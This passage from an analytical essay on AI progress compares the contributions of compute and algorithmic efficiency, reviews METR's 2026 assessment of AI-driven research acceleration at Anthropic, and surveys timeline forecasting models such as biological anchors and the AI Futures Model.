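Data and compute are similarly hard to separate because developers use models to filter text and write new training examples. Millidge gives reinforcement learning as another case, because it needs models that already succeed at some tasks, and those models had improved through larger training runs, better data and better algorithms.

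### Distillation and double counting

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho makes a best guess that efficiency improves 10x a year, which would imply a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that algorithms alone produced this gain, because the two models' designs don't look that different. He thinks better data explains much of it, including data from distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher".

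Distillation can make a model look extremely efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train, an apparent gain of about 33x. However, its developer could not have trained it without the teacher. Training both takes 103% of the teacher's compute, so there is no saving. If ten student models share one teacher, each accounts for 10% of the teacher's compute plus its own 3%, and the gain is 7.7x. Each figure is correct for a different case, and the 33x applies to a developer who already has a teacher or can use a competitor's.

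A student trained this way rarely performs much better than its teacher, so distillation should raise estimates of how fast followers catch up more than estimates of how fast the best models improve. Distillation probably does not fully explain high catch-up rates. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is more sceptical about algorithms. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency by perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018. He counts other advances separately: handling longer texts, making better use of particular hardware, improving data, and adding abilities such as reasoning that a single efficiency figure describes poorly. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your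 claims*, compares three families of models, each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes, and finds a gain of more than 10x on one benchmark without distillation or synthetic data.

Byrnes also warns about counting the same improvement twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, making each chip 1.5 times as productive, and they may reasonably call this algorithmic progress. But the company has only twice as much useful compute as it had before the purchase. An analyst who multiplies the doubling by the engineers' 1.5x will credit the company with a threefold gain.

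Byrnes's own accounting shows how hard it is to work out each factor's contribution from the total alone. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later the open-source project nanochat did it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, learning algorithms 5x, better use of hardware 2.5x and data 8x. He presents this split only as a plausible example, and many others would also multiply to 600.

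### Efficiency that leads companies to buy more compute

Better algorithms can also lead developers to buy more compute. After DeepSeek trained a strong model unusually cheaply, Epoch AI argued that demand for chips would rise, although many commentators expected it to fall. Its first reason was that a better algorithm makes a large training run more valuable, because the developer gets a more capable model for the same money. Its second was that a better algorithm makes AI services cheaper, so customers use them in place of other things, such as human labour.

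Better algorithms don't necessarily lead to more spending on compute. More efficient cars, for example, have mostly reduced fuel costs without a matching increase in driving. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then fell, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI's main evidence for a link is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. But this is weak evidence that better algorithms caused the increase, because investors might have spent as much for other reasons.

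If the effect is real, the causal contributions of ideas and compute do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose a new idea doubles efficiency, and the developer therefore triples its compute. Effective compute rises sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, the idea accounts for 39% of the rise and the added compute for 61%. But the developer would not have bought the added compute without the idea, so removing the idea would eliminate the whole gain, while removing only the added compute would eliminate 61% of it.

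Compute can also affect algorithmic progress, since researchers need it to run experiments and, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect, it influences which algorithms companies look for. A forecast of what a chip shortage would do has to include these indirect effects, though a description of how past models differ can leave them out.

### Retraining old methods

Separating the causes requires changing one factor while keeping the others the same. The simplest way is to train an old method with modern amounts of compute. In the invented data, a single model trained with the first year's algorithms and the last year's compute would show which explanation is right. It would score 144 if progress came mostly from compute and 106 if it came mostly from algorithms.

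Gundlach et al. and Patel and Han both used this design, but only with small models. Patel and Han's largest runs used about one four-millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A full-scale test would cost as much as training a leading model and produce one that nobody would want to use. A developer could instead use each old method to train models of several sizies, with up to a hundredth of the compute of its largest run. It would also have to tune the old method as carefully as the new one, since poor settings for the old method would exaggerate the improvement.

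Retraining removes the bias that Whitfill describes, because the researcher sets the compute. It would measure the fixed-algorithm slope and the gain from each new method, but not how much compute researchers needed to find those methods. On their own, then, the results can't be used to predict how algorithms would improve if compute grew more slowly.

### Developers who are short of compute

Developers with little compute seem to offer evidence of how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. If export controls reduce one company's chip supply and its algorithms then improve more slowly than those of similar companies, the difference suggests how large the effect is.

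The effects of compute and ideas are hard to separate because companies learn from each other. A company with few chips can adopt ideas that its competitors tested with far more, so its progress partly reflects their compute. A shortage at one company therefore looks less harmful than a shortage at every company would be. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that such borrowing is unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a company that could copy every innovation immediately would need months to train a new model, and the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show that followers still need a lot of compute for experiments.

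Companies with little compute also differ from the leaders in staff, money and goals, so simply comparing the two groups brings back omitted-variable bias. Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, an event that changes how much compute developers use without otherwise affecting the quality of their algorithms. A local power failure that delays a data centre might qualify, if the company had already chosen its methods. Export controls are less suitable, because a company that expects years of scarcity may have its researchers work on saving compute. Its algorithms would then change along with its compute, so an analyst could not measure the effect of compute alone.

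### Random compute budgets

A company could avoid these problems by assigning compute to its research teams at random, as Ho and Whitfill propose. The teams with more compute would then be no better on average than the others, so a consistent difference in their discoveries must come from the compute. The company could measure the discoveries by testing each team's best method at the same scale and calculating its compute-equivalent gain.

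The compute budgets would have to differ greatly. Suppose a team's progress rises with the 0.67 power of its compute, and luck and skill make the logarithm of progress vary between teams with a standard deviation of 0.7. With 20 teams, half of which get twice the compute, the expected difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to be convincing. Giving those teams four times the compute raises it to about three. With only a twofold difference in compute, the company would need 80 teams to reach three standard errors.

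Teams would also have to keep their results to themselves during the experiment. Otherwise, teams with small budgets would benefit from the others' compute, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of compute. A company racing its competitors would lose some progress by keeping its researchers apart, and more by giving compute to teams it expects to use it badly. Even if a company accepted these losses, an experiment lasting a few months would mostly measure how quickly teams can test the ideas they already have. It would reveal much less about whether years of larger training runs lead researchers to ideas they would not otherwise have had.

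## What sped up Anthropic's progress in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal records to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Tadepalli replied that much of the speedup came from extra compute for experiments. They disagree partly about facts that Anthropic has not published and partly about how to assign credit when one cause leads to another.

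### METR's assessment

METR sent a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees to Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

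The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as statistical error. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for this. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

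METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR saw the redacted evidence and still found several plausible interpretations of much of it.

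The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the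 threshold.

### A single jump or a steeper trend

Part of the rise in AECI came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. The model appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. Todd wrote that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A larger run would cause a one-time jump in capability rather than the lasting increase in the rate of progress that faster research would bring.

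Later models make it less likely that the speedup was a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump with no change in the trend, but that the internal models in METR's data rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

A jump and a steeper trend could both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, and the trend afterwards was 1.63 times as steep as before. If the steeper trend starts ten weeks after Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the figure is 1.69. On this reading, part of METR's 1.9x is a one-time gain. The graph has few models and wide error bars, so it cannot rule out either account. Knowing the training compute of each Claude model would help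 settle this by showing whether Mythos was well above the earlier trend in compute. METR saw data on training compute, but Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

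### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She asks how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress while training compute has kept growing at its old rate.

Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to add one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total means four units a year. Compute still adds one, so algorithms have to add three, which is three times their old rate. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. In general,

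speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / algorithms' earlier share of progress

This gives Cotra a range of 2.5x to 3x, which she widens to 2x to 3x because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra then converts the speed-up in algorithms into labour, using a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, so research input rises with the square root of labour. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4x to 9x.

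The result is sensitive to both inputs. With METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4x, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which requires 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour. With the lower weight on labour suggested by OpenAI's budget, about one-third, doubling overall progress would require 16 to 27 times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that labour may now need to be about 10 times what it would have been on the old trend, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. The law of motion used earlier gives a similar figure for a modest acceleration. Suppose algorithms used to improve 3.5x a year and have improved at twice that logarithmic rate for six months. They are now 1.9 times better than they would have been. If β and λ are both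 1, sustaining the new pace takes 3.7 times as much research input as on the old trend, and 14 times as much labour. If algorithms had improved at three times the old rate, the same calculation would require 110 times as much labour. That is hard to believe, which suggests either that ideas get harder to find more slowly than the calculation assumes or that some other input also grew faster.

### Reported speed-ups at Anthropic

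These figures describe how much faster each researcher works, which is different from adding more researchers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines a 4x speed-up as one where Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with employees who had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. In April, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4x.

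Anthropic staff reported large productivity gains from AI. Todd cites internal surveys in which the median researcher reported being 2x as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, and the average for Mythos was 4x. Cotra mentions informal reports of about 12x with the latest internal models. Such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey in May and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse questions. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

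In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR based an estimate of the speed-up on the amount of code merged, to avoid relying on self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI sped up only the coding, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives an overall speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8x.

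This estimate hardly depends on whether code can replace other kinds of work. If it cannot, researchers spend less of their time coding once AI makes it fast, so they must code more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code. In one of Kwa's cases, researchers code 23 times as fast but spend only 17% of their time on it, and their overall speed-up is still 2.75x. If code is a good substitute, they spend more of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed produces the same amount of code. If they code 4.8 times as fast and spend 83% of their time on it, the overall speed-up is 2.9x.

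The quality of the code matters more to the estimate. If AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, it falls to around 2x. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x from coding alone, and he says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

| Source | Basis | Researcher speed-up |
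|---|---|---|
| Anthropic survey, cited by Todd | Self-reports, Opus 4.6 | 2x (median) |
| Anthropic survey, cited by Todd | Self-reports, Mythos Preview | 4x |
| Greenblatt, cited by Todd | Judgement, spring 2026 | 1.6x |
| Kwa | Code output, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5x |
| Cotra | Inferred from METR's acceleration | about 10x |
| Anthropic staff, cited by Cotra | Informal self-reports, latest internal models | 12x |

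Cotra finds it surprising that 10x and 12x are so close, and takes this as support for her calculation. The agreement is weaker evidence because earlier self-reports far exceeded outside estimates. With Cotra's equal weights, Kwa's estimate of 2.5x would make algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast and speed up overall progress by only 1.3x to 1.4x. His estimate predates the newest internal models and counts only help with code, so the true speed-up in October was probably higher. But another cause may also have contributed to the gap between 1.4x and METR's 1.9x.

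### The case for experiment compute

On 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. The omission could be large, since experiments used about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

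Tadepalli uses exponents from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With this formula, the benefit of one more chip-hour depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI doubles effective labour, each extra chip-hour becomes more valuable, and the company gains by buying more until compute has also doubled. This assumes that the price of compute stays the same and that each further unit of progress is worth as much as the last. Labour and compute then rise by the same factor, and AI's direct contribution is 55% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale.

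METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the resulting split as 44% for AI, 36% for compute and 20% for other causes.

The split changes if compute rises less than labour. Suppose AI raises effective labour fourfold and Anthropic doubles experiment compute, both relative to their old trends. Labour then multiplies research input by 4^0.55, or 2.14, and compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, for a combined factor of 2.9. In base-2 logarithms, labour contributes 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 and compute 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, so labour's share is 71% and compute's is 29%. If other causes still account for 20% of the acceleration, AI's share is 71% of the remaining 80%, or 57%.

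| Experiment compute relative to old trend | Research input | Labour's share of the increase | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2.1x | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5x | 2.6x | 81% | 65% |
| 2x | 2.9x | 71% | 57% |
| 2.8x | 3.4x | 62% | 50% |
| 4x | 4.0x | 55% | 44% |

All rows assume that labour rises fourfold. AI's share falls below half only if compute rises more than about 2.8-fold. With OpenAI's budget weights, however, doubling compute would lower AI's share to 40%.

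Rising prices are the main reason to expect a smaller increase in compute. A company with four times the effective labour would only double its compute if the last chip-hour cost 46% more than before. That premium is plausible, since Anthropic paid well above multi-year prices for short-term capacity in 2026 and Todd reported a 30% rise in compute prices over four months. Taking chips away from customers also loses sales. Tadepalli considers rising costs, but the increase would have to be steep to restore most of AI's share. Labour accounts for 80% of the combined effect only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5x with every doubling.

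Another objection is that Anthropic could not reallocate its chips quickly enough. According to Barlark, Tadepalli answers that leading developers constantly review how they allocate compute, and that the objection requires Anthropic to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. He also cites researchers in METR's report who say they can try many more ideas at once, and one who now feels limited by ideas and compute instead of code. Those remarks support the claim that AI made compute more valuable, but they do not show how much more of it researchers received.

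An input can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew 4x a year both before and after October 2025, it contributed a great deal to progress in both periods but nothing to the change in pace. The 4x annual growth in spending that You reports doesn't show whether experiment compute grew faster than before, because it also includes spending on serving customers. With total spending up 4x in a year, experiment spending would have grown 2.7x if its share fell from a half to a third, and 6x if its share rose from a third to a half.

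Quarterly figures for Anthropic's experiment compute from early 2024 onward would largely settle how much it grew. They would have to separate the chips that run experiments from those that run AI agents doing researchers' work, because the formula counts the agents as labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Figures for earlier quarters matter as much as future ones, because a growth rate can't be calculated from a single snapshot.

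### Credit for compute that AI made worth buying

Even a complete series would not settle how much of the speedup to attribute to AI. Suppose Anthropic doubled its experiment compute only because AI had made researchers more productive. AI would then have caused the whole increase in research input from 1 to 2.9, because without it Anthropic would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. In that case METR's 80% could be right, with the remaining 20% due to unrelated factors. Tadepalli thinks METR may have counted this way, but readers can't check because of Anthropic's redactions.

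If the company instead keeps the chips and loses only the AI assistance, research input falls from 2.9 to 1.4, and labour's share of the credit is 71% on a logarithmic scale. This calculation covers only what each input contributes directly and leaves out why the company bought the chips.

It is not clear which of these methods applies to Anthropic's threshold. The threshold excludes acceleration caused by compute, but AI may have caused the growth in compute. If Anthropic treats compute as a separate cause, AI's direct contribution could fall short of a doubling even though overall progress has doubled. If Anthropic also credits AI with the growth in compute, it could be over the threshold on the same facts. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

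The relevant comparison for regulation keeps the AI and removes the extra compute. In the example, holding experiment compute to its old trend would lower research input from 2.9 to 2.1 times its old path. If algorithms previously provided half of progress, the overall speed-up would initially fall from about 2x to 1.6x. Tadepalli concludes that his argument supports limits on research compute. Such a limit could matter a great deal even if AI originally caused the acceleration, but in this formula it would not remove the gain from faster researchers.

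Anthropic's records of its compute decisions, along with the amount of experiment compute it had expected to need without AI assistance, would show how much of the extra compute was due to AI. If the company had already ordered the chips and assigned them to experiments before its researchers sped up, AI assistance did not cause the increase in experiment compute. If managers moved chips from other uses because researchers had more ideas worth testing, AI assistance did cause the increase. METR would still need to say which comparison its 80% describes, because what counts as AI's share is a matter of definition.

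## Combining compute and algorithms in a forecast

Developers are unlikely to run such experiments soon, so forecasters have to assume how algorithmic progress will respond when compute growth changes. Most published forecasts follow one of three rules, which give the same predictions as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate but different ones once it slows.

### Three rules and their premises

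The independent rule extrapolates compute and algorithms separately and adds their logarithmic growth rates. It assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress doesn't depend on how fast compute grows. This may be roughly true when compute growth slows for a few months, because researchers still have results from earlier experiments to work through. It may also hold for one company that runs short of chips while its competitors keep publishing.

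Under the proportional rule, algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues used this rule for their OpenAI projection. The rule holds only if experiment compute is the only input limiting discovery, experiments keep a constant share of research compute, and the slowdown lasts long enough for algorithmic progress to settle at its new pace.

In a feedback model, experiment compute, human researchers and AI systems together produce better algorithms, which make the AI systems better at research. The forecaster must choose a weight for each input, an elasticity of substitution, and a rate at which ideas get harder to find. This is the most realistic of the rules, but it depends on several numbers that nobody has measured well.

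One quantity connects the three: the share of past algorithmic growth that came from growth in compute, written s. If compute growth falls to a fraction k of its old logarithmic rate, then

new algorithmic growth = old algorithmic growth × (1 − s + s × k)

The independent rule sets s to 0 and the proportional rule sets it to 1. A feedback model usually implies something in between.

### One slowdown under each rule

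In the opening example, algorithms had been improving 3x a year when the chip shortage cut compute growth from 4x to 2x a year. Before the shortage, compute added 1.39 a year in natural logarithms and algorithms added 1.10, for a total of 2.48. After it, effective compute grows at 72% of its old rate if the trends are independent and 50% under the proportional rule. If half of past algorithmic growth came from compute growth, algorithms add 0.82 and compute adds 0.69, which together are 61% of the old rate.

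| Rule | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Share of old logarithmic rate | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3x | 12x | 100% | 2.8 |
| Independent (s = 0) | 3x | 6x | 72% | 3.9 |
| Feedback (s = 0.5) | 2.3x | 4.6x | 61% | 4.6 |
| Proportional (s = 1) | 1.7x | 3.5x | 50% | 5.6 |

Compute's share of the growth in research input would likely be above one half if labour grew only through human hiring. If experiment compute grows 4x a year, with a weight of two-thirds based on OpenAI's budget, and staff grow 1.6x a year, compute provides 86% of that growth. Effective compute then grows at 53% of its old rate, and the thousandfold gain takes 5.2 years. With the same weight, labour would have to grow 16x a year for compute's share to fall to half. No company can hire that fast, though AI systems doing research might supply the rest of the labour.

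But AI labour also depends on compute. If it grows only because AI systems improve and developers have more chips to run them on, slower compute growth eventually slows AI labour too. If compute growth halves and nothing else drives growth, every other growth rate in the model eventually halves, and the feedback model gives the same 50% as the proportional rule. This does not hold if the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate on its own, as in a software-only singularity. Growth then has no steady rate, and a compute slowdown only delays the acceleration.

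The figures for the proportional rule also leave out the lag before algorithms slow down. If λ is 1 in the law of motion, algorithmic progress takes about seven months to lose half of its excess speed, so the thousandfold gain takes 5.1 years instead of 5.6.

### Counting compute twice

The total ratio of past capability growth to past compute growth already includes algorithmic progress. A forecaster who multiplies future compute growth by this ratio and then adds a separate trend for algorithms counts that progress twice.

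In the example, effective compute used to grow 1.79 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying compute's growth rate of 1.39 by 1.79 gives the correct rate for effective compute, 2.48, or 12x a year. Adding another 1.10 for algorithms counts them twice, which raises the forecast to 36x a year and makes it 27 times too high after three years. The mistake also hides most of the effect of a slowdown in compute. If compute growth slowed to 2x a year, the forecaster would predict effective compute growth of 2.34, or 94% of the old rate, while the ratio alone implies 50%.

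The same mistake is easy to make with time horizons. In the earlier example, the total ratio was 0.95, the fixed-algorithm slope was 0.47, and compute and algorithms each grew 3.5x a year. Applying 0.95 to effective compute instead of research compute gives a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 7. That happens to be close to the pace METR measured in late 2026, so a forecaster who made this mistake in 2025 would have looked unusually accurate. The opposite mistake, applying the slope to compute alone, leaves out algorithms and gives 14 months.

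A forecaster can check for both mistakes by entering past growth rates into the formula and comparing the result with past progress. If the formula predicts more progress than happened, it probably counts something twice.

### Carrying uncertainty through to dates

A forecaster who is unsure of a coefficient can draw it at random many times from a range of plausible values, calculate a date for each draw, and report the spread of dates. But the inputs are related. Algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at 2x to 50x a year, is an example. If algorithms improved faster than forecasters thought, effective compute will grow faster in future. But past gains in capability must also have taken more effective compute than they thought, so the next gain of the same size will take more too.

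The table shows how many years a developer needs to reach a target after the same slowdown, from 4x to 2x compute growth. In the middle columns, the target is fixed at a thousandfold gain in effective compute. In the last two, it is the level of capability that the old trend would have reached in 2.8 years.

| Past algorithmic progress | Fixed target, independent | Fixed target, proportional | Capability target, independent | Capability target, proportional |
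|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 5.0 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 3x a year | 3.9 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 10x a year | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 50x a year | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

With a fixed target, the answers range from 1.5 to 6.6 years, and most of the spread comes from the rate of algorithmic progress. With a capability target, they range from 3.2 to 5.6 years, and the choice of rule matters more than the rate. A forecaster who samples the rate and the target independently when both come from the same history will therefore report too wide a range of dates and focus on the rate when the choice of rule matters more.

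### Biological anchors and the Direct Approach

Early compute-based forecasts used fixed targets, which made them sensitive to errors in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She compared the task with several biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. The largest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was the computation performed by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She weighted the comparisons and combined them into one probability distribution.

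Ajeya Cotra compared the compute needed to train transformative AI with her separate projections of spending, compute prices and algorithmic progress. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes her algorithmic trend as a steady exponential fall in the compute required. Her calculation did not make algorithmic progress depend on compute. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

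Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, kept the independent trends but based its estimate of the compute required on a scaling law instead of the brain. Scaling laws predict how closely a model's text resembles human text. Epoch AI used one to estimate how much compute a model would need to write text as long as a scientific paper that a human judge couldn't tell from an expert's work. Since there may be ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating it this well, Epoch AI treated the estimate as an upper limit and shifted its distribution of compute requirements downwards.

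The model then ran many simulations, each drawing a compute requirement, growth rates for spending and hardware, a rate of algorithmic progress and a limit on how far algorithms could improve. For the algorithmic rate, Epoch AI started with computer vision, where efficiency had improved about 2.5x a year, and multiplied that rate by a guess about how well it would carry over to transformative AI. The median date was 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084.

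Epoch AI did not present these dates as its overall view, and warned that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very long timelines. One likely reason is that the trends in these models cannot affect each other. If a simulation samples slow algorithmic progress, it leaves out the possibility that investors spend more to compensate or that AI systems help with the research.

### From independent trends to feedback

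Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 kept biological estimates of the compute required but let AI speed up its own development. As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it, Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. In the model, as effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks and adds to research input. The added research improves software, which raises effective compute further.

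Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy, where automation raises output and investors decide how much to spend on compute. Expanding compute quickly costs extra in the model, so a developer can't instantly turn higher revenue into more chips. Davidson's model originally predicted full automation in about 2040, and *GATE* with its median settings predicts it in 2034.

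### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains the feedback model that it has updated most often. Its inputs are projections of the leading developer's compute and human workforce, along with estimates of how quickly AI systems improve at research. It divides compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. In the notation used so far, the core of the model is

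effective compute = training compute × A

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × research effort

Experiment throughput depends on experiment compute and coding labour, both human and AI. In the model, compute and labour are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so even unlimited coding labour cannot fully make up for a shortage of compute. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. It multiplies the value of every experiment, so researchers with better taste can speed up progress without more compute.

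A compute slowdown in the forecast means that the developer trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and has fewer chips for AI coders. Research taste also improves more slowly, because it depends on effective compute in the forecasting model.

The earliest milestone the model tracks is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. In 38% of simulations using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, research taste alone was enough to keep progress accelerating after full automation.

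The model predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive using a threshold in effective compute, which the forecasters originally estimated from METR's time horizons. They chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extrapolated the past relationship between horizon and effective compute to find the threshold. For example, suppose AI has an 80% horizon of 3 hours that doubles every 4 months, effective compute grows 12x a year, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must then double 9.4 times, which takes 3.1 years, so the threshold is about 2,400 times the current level of effective compute. Requiring a horizon of three working years instead raises the threshold to about 9,000 times the current level and adds half a year.

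This threshold is a capability target, so errors in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress partly cancel. If compute growth then fell from 4x to 2x a year, the 3.1 years would lengthen to 4.3 years if the trends are independent, or to 6.3 years under the proportional rule.

The shape of the extrapolation matters more. The forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at every task length would have no finite horizon. In December 2025, with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, assuming instead that every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about 4 months, the forecast arrival was 2030 even under that assumption.

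The AI Futures Project also published a breakdown of why its new model predicted automated coding about five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller benefit from partly automated research, including diminishing returns | 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
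| New settings, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

The old model used labour as the only input to better software. It also assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. About two years of the delay thus came from how the model treated compute and labour, before any compute slowdown had happened.

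### The updates of April and August 2026

The forecasters soon moved their dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

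That second change shows how weakly grounded the threshold was, since no measurement determines which horizon is long enough. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set it. One used the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They preferred the other, which used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

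In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters inferred from Anthropic's staff surveys after a correction, would move the date to November 2027. Like other self-reports, the surveys may overstate the gain, but that matters less here if the exaggeration stays constant, because the method depends heavily on the trend.

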